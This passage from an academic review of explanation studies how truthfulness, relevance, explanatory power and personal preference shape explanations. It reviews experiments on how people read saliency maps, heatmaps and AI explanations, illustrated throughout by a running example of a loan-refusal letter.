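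People seem to care about both truthfulness and relevance. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tie truthfulness to the listener's beliefs and relevance to the listener's actions. Participants in their experiments tried to improve both, and when the two conflicted, they made a gradual trade-off instead of always putting one first. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) point out that everyday speech has many harmless examples of this trade-off, such as rounding the time. They gave language models tests designed for people and found that training on human feedback had made the models both more honest and more helpful.

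### One letter for several goals

A lender that writes to thousands of people can't ask each of them what they plan to do. Harding and colleagues let an unsure speaker weight each possible decision and add up the weighted utilities. Suppose the lender thinks a customer with Eva and Finn's beliefs is equally likely to be able to contest a default or to raise their income. Citing either flag alone is worth 0.15 on average and citing both is worth 0.3, so the longer sentence is better unless the extra words lower the reader's utility by more than 0.15.

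Sometimes the explainee's goal hardly affects which facts they need to hear. In another version of the roof example, the speaker can't tell whether the neighbour wants to prevent a fire or start one for the insurance money. The neighbour should replace a dangerous roof in the first case and keep it in the second, but he needs to hear about the thatch in both. An explainer may therefore need to know only which facts the explainee's decision depends on.

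Harding and colleagues use this idea to reinterpret Hanson's road accident, in which a physician, a carriage-builder and a town planner each gave a different cause of death. They think all three describe parts of the same causal model, and that readers guess from each profession who is listening and what that audience has to decide. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked whether the driver was distracted, an answer about haemorrhage would not help.

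### Advice instead of reasons

If usefulness is all that matters, the lender could write "contest the default", and Eva would gain 0.3, the same as from an explanation. When the explainer knows the decision and all the options, a measure of utility alone gives no reason to prefer an explanation to a recommendation. Harding and colleagues acknowledge that someone with a single known choice to make would usually ask for a recommendation.

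Reasons become more valuable when the explainee knows something the explainer doesn't. The lender may not know that Eva kept her bank statements or that Finn could get extra shifts. If it explains the refusal, each can combine the reasons with what they know about their own options. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. "Cross after that car passes!" helps with one car, but "Look both ways!" also helps with cars the speaker can't see and with other streets. In their simulations, the speaker who pushed for a single best action did worse across all choices than the one who left the choice to the listener.

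Even instructions seem to work better when they give people information they can use. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*) collected 1,200 explanations by asking 50 people to write directions to a treasure on each of 24 maps. A language model translated each explanation into a simple program for a simulated player who could see only nearby squares. An explanation scored well if the player reached the treasure by a short route and rarely had to consult the directions again.

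For one map, "Proceed as best you can to the top right" got a low score, a list of key presses got a middling one, and directions that used walls and boxes as landmarks got a high one. Another 50 people rated explanations with higher scores as more helpful, while word count predicted their ratings poorly. These results show that one can measure an explanation's usefulness by simulating what somebody would do with it, although the explanations here are directions rather than answers to why-questions.

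### Explainers with their own goals

Harding and colleagues assume that the speaker wants only to help. A lender may have other interests. Suppose disputes are expensive to handle, so the lender never cites a default, though all its explanations are still true. When it could cite either low income or an address mismatch, it picks at random.

If Eva trusts the explanation "because of low income", she lowers her estimate of her chance of success from 0.615 to 0.444. If contesting a default cost 0.6, she would now decide not to contest, whereas without any explanation she would have contested and gained 0.4. She would therefore lose the loan because the lender gave her a true explanation. No test of faithfulness would reveal the problem, because her low income did contribute to the refusal.

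*Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* describes how, when speaker and hearer want different things, what is relevant to one may not be relevant to the other. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) model a listener who takes the speaker's motives into account. If Eva knew about the lender's habit, she would realise that it would have avoided mentioning a default in any case, and her chance would stay at exactly 0.615. Vigilance would keep the explanation from misleading her, but she still wouldn't learn the fact that the lender left out.

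Harding and colleagues' measure can still expose such a lender, as long as whoever applies it uses Eva's utilities and not the lender's. An auditor could check whether the explanations customers receive are the most useful of the true ones available, which is a stricter test than checking whether they are true.

### Questions with no decision attached

Most people who ask why the sky is blue have no plans that depend on the answer. Harding and colleagues reply that a decision problem can be very abstract, as in the manipulation game. They extend this to people who look for explanations on their own, such as a scientist running an experiment. They say such a person is trying to become able to answer a why-question from an imagined listener with similar goals.

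Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, give curiosity a more direct role. Like Gärdenfors, they assume that people ask why when something surprises them. They add that a helpful explainer wants to reduce their surprise now and in the future. If the explainee has a mental model *m*, and *r*(*m*, *x*) is that model after hearing explanation *x*, the value of the explanation is

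$$V(x) = E_m\left[\sum_{t' \geq t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, p\bigl(e_{t'} \mid r(m, x)\bigr)\right].$$

Here $e_{t'}$ is what happens at time *t'*, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives future events less weight. The explainer doesn't know *m*, but can estimate it from what the explainee has and hasn't asked about. The explainer then subtracts a penalty for the length of the explanation and a *social cost* for telling the explainee things they already know, which can seem condescending.

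In a test of the model, 100 people suggested explanations for the unexpected route someone took while leading a friend to a shop. A street might have been closed, or the guide might have needed cash. If the friend asked about one turn but hadn't asked about an earlier one, people took this as a sign of what the friend already knew. Some also mentioned a closed street in advance because it would cause another puzzling turn later.

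The model accounted for 88% of the variation in how often people chose each statement. Without the social cost, this figure fell to 51%, because the model kept adding facts that the friend already knew. It fell to 81% when the model ignored future surprises. It fell only to 86% when the model ignored the friend's earlier silence, so that part of the model added little in these scenarios. For the lender, the social cost is a further reason not to tell Ana that her income is low.

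Chandra and colleagues have also built a program that explains puzzling results in the programming language JavaScript, such as why adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text. The program looks for a mistaken version of JavaScript's rules that would have led the user to expect a different result, then corrects the mistake. The user doesn't have to say what they plan to do with the answer.

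Surprise doesn't fully explain curiosity either. Chandra and colleagues point out that people ask why when ten coin tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, although any other exact sequence is equally improbable. Nobody who asks why the sky is blue expected it to be another colour. Chandra and colleagues suggest that people also consider what they might learn from an answer.

A theory could add a utility for learning, or for simple explanations that people like for their own sake. But if it can add a new utility whenever someone likes an explanation that serves no other purpose, it can fit any preference and predicts very little. To avoid this, researchers need to specify the utilities before they see which explanations people choose, as Kirfel and colleagues did with the points in their game show.

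## Which kinds of explanation people prefer

Eva wants to hear about her default because that explanation gets her a loan. Her preference is about outcomes, so utilities for actions and their results can represent it. But people may also prefer one explanation to another because it is simpler, broader or more familiar. They have a preference over explanations themselves if they would still choose one when both led to the same decision and result.

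The two kinds of preference can conflict. Suppose Eva's file shows all three flags, and she likes explanations that name a single cause. The lender offers her two true letters, one that reads "because of the default" and one that lists all three flags, and she picks the short one. If she takes it literally, she will waste 0.7 on a hopeless dispute that the long letter would have prevented. A lender that asked customers which letter they liked better, and then sent everyone the more popular one, could therefore leave them worse off.

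### Good's adjustable weight

Chajewska and Halpern had no rule for choosing between a more powerful explanation and a more probable one. The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed a formula for the trade-off in 1968. Glass (2023), in *Information and Explanatory Goodness*, writes it as

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)^{\gamma}}{P(e)}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

where *h* is the explanation and *e* the explanandum. Without the term $P(h)^\gamma$, this is the logarithm of Chajewska and Halpern's ratio. Good called that part *weak* explanatory power, because adding irrelevant details to an explanation does not change it. The whole formula measures *strong* explanatory power, which irrelevant details reduce. Good and McMichael, in *A Pragmatic Modification of Explicativity for the Acceptance of Hypotheses*, use the name *explicativity*.

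The weight $\gamma$ determines how much an explanation's improbability counts against it. If $\gamma$ were 0, only power would matter. If $\gamma$ were 1, the formula would give the logarithm of *P*(*h* | *e*), so the best explanation would be the most probable one.

Two journalists, Gwen and Hugo, know the lender's rule and how common each flag is, but they know nothing about Ana. They have the same beliefs about her refusal, and neither has a decision to make. Gwen's $\gamma$ is 0.5 and Hugo's is 0.8.

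| Explanation | Power in bits | Prior probability | Gwen's score | Hugo's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.79 | 0.2 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| Low income and default | 3.27 | 0.04 | 0.94 | −0.45 |

Gwen prefers the longer explanation and Hugo the shorter one. Mentioning the low income adds 1.47 bits of power but makes the explanation a fifth as probable, a penalty of 2.32$\gamma$ bits. The longer explanation is therefore better for anyone whose $\gamma$ is below about 0.63.

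Glass argues that $\gamma$ should be ½. The score is then half the difference between what an explanation gains and what it costs:

$$\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e)} - \log \frac{1}{P(h \mid e)}.$$

On this view, an explanation is good if it reduces surprise by more than the improbability it still has once the explanandum is known.

Glass tests this on two theories that their supporters rescued with an extra assumption. In 1950, L. Ron Hubbard presented a woman who, he said, could remember every moment of her life thanks to his therapy, Dianetics. When she could not answer questions such as what she had eaten for breakfast on a particular day in 1942, Hubbard said the word "now" had frozen her in the present. Her failure was not surprising, so this explanation gained little, and it remained very improbable. When the orbit of Uranus seemed to contradict Newton's theory, astronomers proposed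 an unknown planet, which turned out to be Neptune. The orbit had been very surprising, and given that orbit, an unknown planet was fairly probable.

This is a good argument for where to draw the line between good and bad explanations. But it doesn't show that Hugo is making a mistake, because he agrees with Gwen about every probability and just minds improbability more than she does.

Good's formula suits someone choosing among hypotheses that may be false. It suits the lender less well, because the lender can look up what happened. If a clerical error that affects one file in 10,000 caused a refusal, the formula would deduct 13.3$\gamma$ bits from the true explanation just because such errors are rare.

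Good also treated improbability as a measure of complexity. This works when someone adds facts with "and" but fails when they add them with "or". "She has a default or an address mismatch" has a probability of 0.36, so it counts as simpler than "she has a default", although it is longer and harder to use. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests, as an intuition rather than a definition, subtracting the length of the explanation instead. Its example is a circuit that outputs 1 for every input. Checking every input would prove this, but the proof would be a bad explanation because it replaces one apparent coincidence with a long list of them. A penalty for length would also be closer to what Eva dislikes about the long letter.

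A small change to the formula can remove the disagreement between readers. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* adds $\gamma$ times the probability itself, where Good added $\gamma$ times its logarithm. The prior probabilities of Gwen and Hugo's two explanations differ by only 0.16, which can't outweigh 1.47 bits of power for any $\gamma$ up to 1, so both journalists would prefer the longer explanation by this measure.

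### Many values in one sum

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, divide the support for an explanation into more parts. Psychologists have found that people judge explanations by many criteria, whereas Bayes's rule gives each explanation a single probability. Wojtowicz and DeDeo reconcile these by showing that several of the criteria are terms in Bayes's rule. For an explanation *E* and facts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, leaving out a constant that is the same for every explanation,

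$$\log p(E \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(x \mid E)}{\prod_i p(x_i \mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \log T_j(E)}_{\text{theoretical values}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(E)}_{\text{context}}.$$

*Descriptiveness* measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. *Co-explanation* measures how much better it predicts the facts together. People can judge the *theoretical values* before they see any facts. These include simplicity, the *power* to make definite predictions, and *unification*, which is how much co-explanation one would expect if the explanation were true. A final term covers background knowledge, such as how much one trusts the people involved.

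Suppose Ana and two neighbours apply on the same day, and the lender refuses all three. One explanation is that each had their own flags, which gives each refusal an independent probability of 0.104. Another is that the lender secretly tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to refuse everyone from their street or no one. Gwen and Hugo both give the secret policy a prior probability of one in a thousand. Hugo adds up the terms unweighted, but Gwen counts co-explanation twice.

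| | Separate reasons | Secret policy |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | −9.80 | −3.00 |
| Co-explanation | 0 | 2.00 |
| Theoretical values and context | 0 | −9.97 |
| Hugo's total | −9.80 | −10.97 |
| Gwen's total | −9.80 | −8.97 |

This time, one of them would be wrong to believe the explanation they prefer, because by their own probabilities, separate reasons are more than twice as likely as the secret policy. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think conspiracy theories appeal to people who overvalue co-explanation in this way, or undervalue simplicity. They add that some conspiracies are real, so the appeal of a hidden connection isn't proof of error. Their account is a proposal, and they did not measure anybody's weights.

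The formula gives a reason to distrust Gwen's weights. Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine doctors who explain patients' temperature and blood oxygen. If the doctors recorded "temperature minus oxygen" instead, some co-explanation would become descriptiveness, but the sum of the two would stay the same. Someone who weighs the two equally would therefore rank explanations the same way whichever quantities the doctors recorded, while someone who gives co-explanation double weight might change their ranking.

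### Simple, broad and complicated answers

In 2007, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published experiments in which people explained the symptoms of sick aliens, and the simplest explanation did not always fit best. According to Wojtowicz and DeDeo, people's choices were consistent with a value for descriptiveness and a constant penalty for more elaborate explanations. Because these values are logarithms, a more elaborate explanation has to do better by a fixed ratio to overcome the penalty. With a penalty of 2 bits, for instance, people would choose two diseases over one only if the two accounted for the symptoms more than four times as well.

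People sometimes prefer narrow explanations to broad ones. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe a study in which participants considered why Lois painted her nails in the shower. She might be afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug, or she might be obsessive-compulsive. The second explanation would also account for many other things she might do, but participants tended to prefer narrower explanations. This may be sensible when nobody has observed the other behaviour, since a broad explanation then predicts things that may not be true.

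Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, compared four formal measures with people's explanations. Pearl's *most probable explanation* and the *explanation tree* both rank explanations by their probability given the evidence. The explanation tree adds one variable at a time, choosing whichever is most informative about the remaining unknowns. *Most relevant explanation* scores an explanation by how well it predicts the evidence compared with its rivals. The *causal explanation tree* scores an explanation by how much more probable the effect would become if someone brought about the proposed causes.

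In the first experiment, 109 people read about one of two causal structures and wrote down the single best explanation. In one structure, a genetic risk factor and a vaccine affect whether an alien gets a disease. The other has four possible causes. In one version of this story, a fever requires two proteins. The first disease produces both, the second produces one, and the third and fourth each produce the other. Participants could always see how common each disease was. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking matched how often people gave each explanation, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

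| Measure | Risk factor and vaccine | Four possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | 0.32 | −0.06 |
| Explanation tree | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Most relevant explanation | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Causal explanation tree | 0.93 | 0.22 |

In a second experiment, 165 people rated explanations that the researchers supplied. The causal explanation tree again matched their ratings best, followed by most relevant explanation, although the differences between the measures were smaller.

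These results count against treating the best explanation as the most probable one, as Good's formula does when $\gamma$ is 1. They support the two more successful measures less strongly, because neither fitted the four-cause story well, and the causal explanation tree gave the same score to all 38 combinations of facts that would guarantee the effect.

The story with four causes also complicates the idea that people like simple explanations. The most popular answer, given by 43% of participants, was the second and third causes together, even though this was less probable and more complicated than the first cause alone, which 40% named. Pacer and colleagues found this surprising. One possible reason is *complexity matching*, a tendency that Wojtowicz and DeDeo mention, in which people expect a complicated event to have a complicated explanation.

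Participants split almost evenly, even though they had the same information and no practical decision to make. As Pacer and colleagues point out, a method that always produces a single best explanation can't reproduce this split. But each person gave only one explanation, so the experiment can't show whether they had lasting tastes, as Gwen and Hugo do, or would have answered differently the next day.

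### Learning what someone likes

A program that adapts its explanations to people's tastes needs information about them, which Schneider and Handali (2019) call *explainee data* in *Personalized Explanation for Machine Learning*. It can use this data to adjust how complex an explanation is, which information comes first, and whether the information appears as words, numbers or colours. For instance, a program that explains a diagnosis by citing similar patients could show a paediatrician children's cases.

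Some programs already have the data they need to adapt an explanation to the person receiving it. A website that recommends products can use the reviews a customer has written. Other programs have to ask people questions or let them adjust the explanation. Adapting to a category of people, such as experts, takes less data than adapting to each individual but ignores differences within the category.

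A program could use Good's formula to estimate a person's $\gamma$ from their choices between explanations. If Gwen picks "low income and default" over "default", her $\gamma$ is probably below 0.63. Choices between explanations with other probabilities would narrow the range further, and the program could treat her choices as probabilistic to allow for occasional inconsistent answers.

However, Gwen's choice is a sign of taste only if she has nothing to gain from either explanation and knows neither fact already. Ana would also learn more from being told about the default than about her low income, and Eva would choose the default because she can contest it. A program that recorded only which explanation each of them clicked might treat all these choices as signs of taste. To measure taste, it would have to offer explanations that were equally informative and equally useful to the person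 choosing.

Schneider and Handali also list drawbacks. Answering questions takes effort, and the answers may be sensitive. A lender that recorded customers' IQ to adjust its letters would hold much more intrusive data than one that recorded whether they liked charts. Fairness is another concern, and one possible goal is to give everyone explanations of the same quality. A lender that sent short letters to customers who like them would miss this goal if those customers then made worse decisions.

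Another approach is to observe what people can do with an explanation. According to Schneider and Handali, Lage and colleagues (2018) had people learn a classification task from explanations of several models, then chose the model whose explanations most helped people make predictions. Human judgement therefore affects the choice of model, but through people's performance on a task rather than their stated preferences. Schneider and Handali likewise distinguish whether an explanation helps someone with a task from whether that person accepts it. A program that learns only from acceptance will get better at producing explanations that people accept, whether or not those explanations help them.

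### When a preference is a bias

People may prefer simple explanations because they correctly judge their own limits. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that simple explanations are easier to remember, apply and teach. Suppose a busy clerk would misapply the lender's full rule one time in ten, but would make no mistakes applying the simplified rule that leaves out addresses. The simplified rule is wrong for 6.4% of applicants, so the clerk is right to prefer it. Suppose a careful colleague who never misapplies the full rule also prefers the simplified one. The colleague would do worse with it, so only the clerk's preference is evidence of what will help.

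The preference alone may therefore not show whether it is a bias. A researcher could let people choose between two explanations, then have them use both on new cases. If they usually do better with the one they chose, their choices are a guide to which explanation is more useful to them. If they do equally well with both, the preference is a harmless matter of taste. If they do worse with the one they chose, the preference is misleading them, unless that explanation saves enough effort to make up for it.

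A preference can also become a bias by changing what someone believes. In a well-known experiment, people read a description of a woman, Linda, that suggests she is politically active. Many judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that people may make this mistake because the longer description connects the facts about Linda. There is nothing wrong with finding the longer description more satisfying. Similarly, Gwen can prefer "low income and default" to "default" without making a mistake, as long as she doesn't conclude that it is more probable.

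The lender would be safest letting taste decide only among true explanations that are about equally useful. Gwen and Hugo could then each have the version they prefer, since neither has a decision to make. Eva would get the long letter even though she prefers the other one, but the lender could start it with a short, useful sentence: "Clearing the default alone will not get you the loan."

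## Experiments with real and simulated explainees

The lender's sentence "Clearing the default alone will not get you the loan" will help Eva only if she reads it as the lender expects. The theories behind such advice assume that explainees update their probabilities by Bayes's rule or revise their beliefs logically, but real people may do neither. Experiments can test whether people read explanations as a formal model predicts. They can also test whether using such a model improves an explainer's results, but this is harder to show because it requires a comparison with an explainer who doesn't use one.

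### How people read a saliency map

A *saliency map* marks the parts of an image that mattered most to a program's decision about it. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose a formula for what people conclude from such a map. They assume that people start by expecting the program to label the image as they would themselves. People then compare the program's map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible label. If *x* is the image, *e* the map and *c* a label, a person's probability that the program chose *c* is

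$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}.$$

The prior *P*(*c* | *x*) is what the person would guess without a map. The likelihood depends on how similar the program's map is to the person's own map for that label, *e<sub>c</sub>*:

$$p(e \mid c, x) \propto \exp\bigl(-\lambda\,[1 - \text{sim}(e, e_c)]\bigr).$$

The similarity is 1 if the two maps highlight the same areas in the same proportions, and 0 if they don't overlap. The number $\lambda$ determines how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike.

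Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.6 probability that a program labelled a picture "toaster" and a 0.4 probability that it chose "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to the area they would circle for a toaster and 0.7 to the area for a quill. If $\lambda$ is 4, the map is about 7.4 times as likely if the label was "quill", so their probability for "quill" rises from 0.4 to 0.83.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula with 89 photographs, of which a neural network had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw the correct label and one alternative, and had to say which the network had chosen. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and their answers supplied the prior. Another group of 46 also saw saliency maps. A further 137 people circled the areas that mattered for one of the labels, and the averages of their drawings supplied the maps *e<sub>c</sub>*.

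Without saliency maps, people chose the correct label 73% of the time, although the network had labelled only a third of the photographs correctly. The maps improved people's accuracy at guessing the network's label by 14 percentage points when that label was wrong and reduced it by about 3 points when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the map than without it. The formula reproduced this pattern, although it contains no information about which labels were wrong. Across the photographs, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's success at guessing the network's label.

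This correlation probably overstates how well the formula captures the effect of the maps. The formula takes its prior from real people's guesses about the same photographs, and if nearly everyone sees a toaster, most will guess "toaster" with or without a map. The prior alone might therefore correlate well with the answers. Yang and colleagues also hadn't planned to calculate the correlation before they collected the data.

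They had planned a fairer test, comparing the formula with the prior alone. They predicted the answers for each photograph after fitting $\lambda$ to the other 88. The full formula's average squared error was lower by 0.014, a statistically significant difference. The formula also did better than a version that compared the maps pixel by pixel, and one in which greater similarity did not always make a label more likely. This is good evidence that people compare a program's explanation with the one they would have given.

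However, the formula averages both the guesses and the drawings over groups of people, so it would predict the same reading for Ana and Ben. The participants also had to work out the decision from an explanation, while Ana knows the decision and wants to know the reason. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that guessing a label is a few steps removed from practical uses such as auditing a program or fixing its mistakes.

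### What readers fill in

Jacovi and colleagues think people often understand a program by imagining themselves in its place. They ask what readers will assume when an explanation leaves something out, and their answer draws on *folk concepts of behaviour*, the ideas people ordinarily use to explain what others do.

One of their examples is a man who robs a bank because he needs money. His need is part of his *internal representation*, the way he sees his situation. If he needs the money to treat an illness, the illness is a *representation cause*, because without it he would see his situation differently. A faulty alarm is an *external cause*. It helps the robbery succeed but doesn't affect what he wants. People understand each cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

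Jacovi and colleagues compare a wide range of explanation methods with this list and find that each leaves out at least one part. Readers may fill the gap with a wrong guess. If Ana is told "Because of the default," she learns about an entry in her file, but not how the lender's program used it. A human clerk might have refused her because the default made her seem unreliable. If she assumes the program also judged her character, she may send the lender a reference from her employer, which can't help because the program only counts flags. The lender could prevent this by adding, "We refuse anyone with two or more flags."

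Highlighted text can be misunderstood in similar ways. People highlight words because they are important, but also because they are easy to forget or need checking later, so someone who reads a program's highlights has to guess what they mean. Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the habit of treating programs like people. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ehsan and colleagues, in which computer science students who specialised in AI and people without that training both attributed human-like thinking to AI. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language.

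Jacovi and colleagues identified where people could misunderstand an explanation, but they did not test their analysis on readers, so it does not show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues measured how much explanations changed people's answers, but their formula has no term for a false belief about how the network works. An experiment could combine the two approaches by asking people to predict a program's decisions and then to say how they think the program reached them.

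### Three measures of value

Even if people read an explanation as expected, it may not help them. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure how much people could gain from an explanation and how much they do gain. Their yardstick is the ideal Bayesian agent, who gains nothing from an explanation that it could have computed itself. Let *R<sub>X</sub>* be this agent's expected utility if it sees the features *X* of each case, and $R_\varnothing$ its expected utility if it sees nothing and always takes the same action. The *theoretic value* is

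$$R_X - R_\varnothing.$$

This is the most anyone could gain from the features. It is the same for every explanation, so it shows whether explanations could help with a task at all.

People may already use much of the information in the features. Let *A<sup>H</sup>* be the decisions they make without an explanation, and $R_{A^H}$ the expected utility of an ideal agent who sees only those decisions. The *human-complementary value* is

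$$R_X - R_{A^H}.$$

An ideal agent would correct any consistent mistakes, so $R_{A^H}$ can be higher than the score people achieve themselves. If doctors always gave the wrong answer, for instance, an ideal agent could reverse their decisions and always be right. Guo and colleagues measure how much a particular explanation *Z* adds by itself by calculating what the agent would gain from seeing *Z* as well as the decisions.

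The *behavioural value* is the average utility that people achieve with an explanation minus what they achieve without it. Measuring it requires an experiment, ideally one that randomizes who gets the explanation.

Suppose clerks predict the lender's decisions from applicants' files and score 1 for each correct prediction. Always predicting approval is right 89.6% of the time, so the theoretic value is 0.104. Clerks who use the simplified rule that leaves out addresses are right 93.6% of the time, so the human-complementary value is 0.064. The table shows how much two pieces of information would add for an ideal agent.

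| Information | Value by itself | Value added to the clerks' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the applicant has both a low income and a default | 0.04 | 0 |
| The number of flags | 0.104 | 0.064 |

Knowing whether both flags are present would help someone who had seen nothing else, but the clerks' predictions already reflect that information. Knowing the number of flags would let an ideal agent correct all the clerks' mistakes. If seeing the number raised the clerks' accuracy to 97%, its behavioural value would be 0.034, about half the possible gain. The lender could then look into why some clerks were ignoring the number.

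### Fake reviews and random highlights

Guo and colleagues used these measures to reanalyse two earlier experiments. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, no better than chance, while a program was right 87% of the time. Some participants saw the program's verdict with a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in its calculation. Others saw it with two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. Another group saw it with randomly shaded words.

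In the other experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, with help from a program. The explanations supported the program's preferred answer, supported both possible answers, or switched between these two formats. In another version, experts supplied the explanations.

The table gives the behavioural value of the explanations, measured as the change in accuracy compared with people who saw the program's verdict without an explanation.

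| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +0.10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +0.07 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 |

The human-complementary measure helps explain the difference between the tasks. In the hotel task, people's own decisions contained only about a fifth of the available information, and the heatmaps and the similar reviews could each supply between a quarter and two-fifths of the rest. In the sentiment task, the explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgements, except for one kind used with book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who had calculated this beforehand would have expected the explanations to fail.

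This would be an easy way to avoid unpromising experiments, because the calculation only needs a small trial in which people work without explanations. But Guo and colleagues already knew the results, and two experiments are too few to show that the measure predicts well. They also argue that an explanation can help people use information in the features even if it contains little information itself. A low value for the explanation alone therefore suggests that it may fail, but doesn't prove that it will.

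An average effect near zero can also hide larger effects in particular cases. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to follow the program even when it was wrong, so the harm in those cases can offset the benefit in the cases it gets right.

The random heatmaps raise a problem for anyone who judges explanations only by their effect on decisions. They revealed nothing about the program's calculation, yet they produced about two-thirds of the improvement that the real heatmaps did. Lai and Tan's other results suggest that they did so by making people agree with the program more often. People agreed with it on 73.4% of reviews when they saw random heatmaps, and on 78.7% when they saw real ones. Because the program was much better at the task than they were, almost anything that increased agreement would raise their scores.

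Suppose people agree with the program on a share *t* of the reviews, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy will then be

$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1 - t).$$

For the real heatmaps, this gives 71.2%, and participants scored 72.5%. People who saw only the verdict scored 61.9%, which corresponds to agreeing with about 66% of verdicts. The gain is therefore roughly what we would expect if the heatmaps had only made people more willing to agree. If the program had been right only 40% of the time, the same increase in agreement would have lowered people's accuracy from about 47% to 44%.

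Lai and Tan point out that people trusted the program significantly more with real heatmaps than with random ones, and conclude that the shading gave people useful information. That may be true, but sensible-looking highlights could also just be more persuasive. If the real heatmaps had helped people spot the program's mistakes, people would have agreed with it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. People did agree with it more often when it was right, but the difference was statistically significant with the random heatmaps and not with the real ones.

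Statements about the program's accuracy had a similar effect. When Lai and Tan told people that the program was right about 50% of the time, people followed it more than when they heard nothing about its accuracy, although that is no better than a coin toss. The effect disappeared when the statement added that this meant "5 out of 10 times".

Lai and Tan's experiment shows that random highlights, like those Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, can improve real people's decisions. Experiments on explanations therefore need a sham explanation for comparison, as drug trials need a placebo. Researchers should also report separately how well people do when the program is wrong. Even with both precautions, they still need to check explanations against the program itself, which would have ruled out the random highlights before anyone saw them.

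### When people like an explanation

Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier than measuring their decisions. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues warned that such subjective measures can be misleading, and so can *proxy tasks*, which stand in for real decisions. Guessing a network's label, as Yang and colleagues' participants did, is a proxy task if the aim is to help someone audit the network.

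Lai and Tan's survey shows that people's impressions can be a poor guide to how well they did and whether an explanation was informative. After judging 20 reviews, participants estimated how many they had got right by choosing one of four ranges. Only about 42% chose the correct range, and most of the others underestimated their score. Participants who said the hints had influenced their decisions did significantly better than those who said they hadn't, but this was true of random heatmaps as well as real ones. People who accepted the random hints would probably have followed the program more often, and so scored better. A lender that asked customers whether its letters had helped could likewise get good ratings for a letter that cited a field at random.

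### Results from 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments on people who worked with AI, reported in 74 papers. Many of the experiments tested several conditions. An effect size measures a difference in performance relative to how much individual results vary. Guo and colleagues mistakenly cited the analysis as covering 370 studies.

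On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (effect size −0.23). Giving people explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to them.

The relative ability of the people and the AI mattered much more. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people were right on 55% of hotel reviews, the AI on 73%, and the two together on 69%. For identifying birds, the corresponding figures were 81%, 73%, and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI.

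The result for explanations is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because it comes from comparing conditions across different studies. The studies with explanations may have used harder tasks or less accurate programs. Vaccaro and colleagues also recorded only whether people received an explanation, not whether it suited them. Their analysis gives a reason to doubt that explanations help in general, but it doesn't test whether tailoring an explanation to its reader makes it more useful.

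In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see whether participants had a chance to learn. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which people found out the correct answers as they went along.

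| Conditions with explanations | Number of effect sizes | Compared with the better of human and AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback on the correct answers | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The brackets show the range of plausible values. The result with feedback is uncertain, since the range includes zero. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so some other difference between the studies may be responsible. In conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

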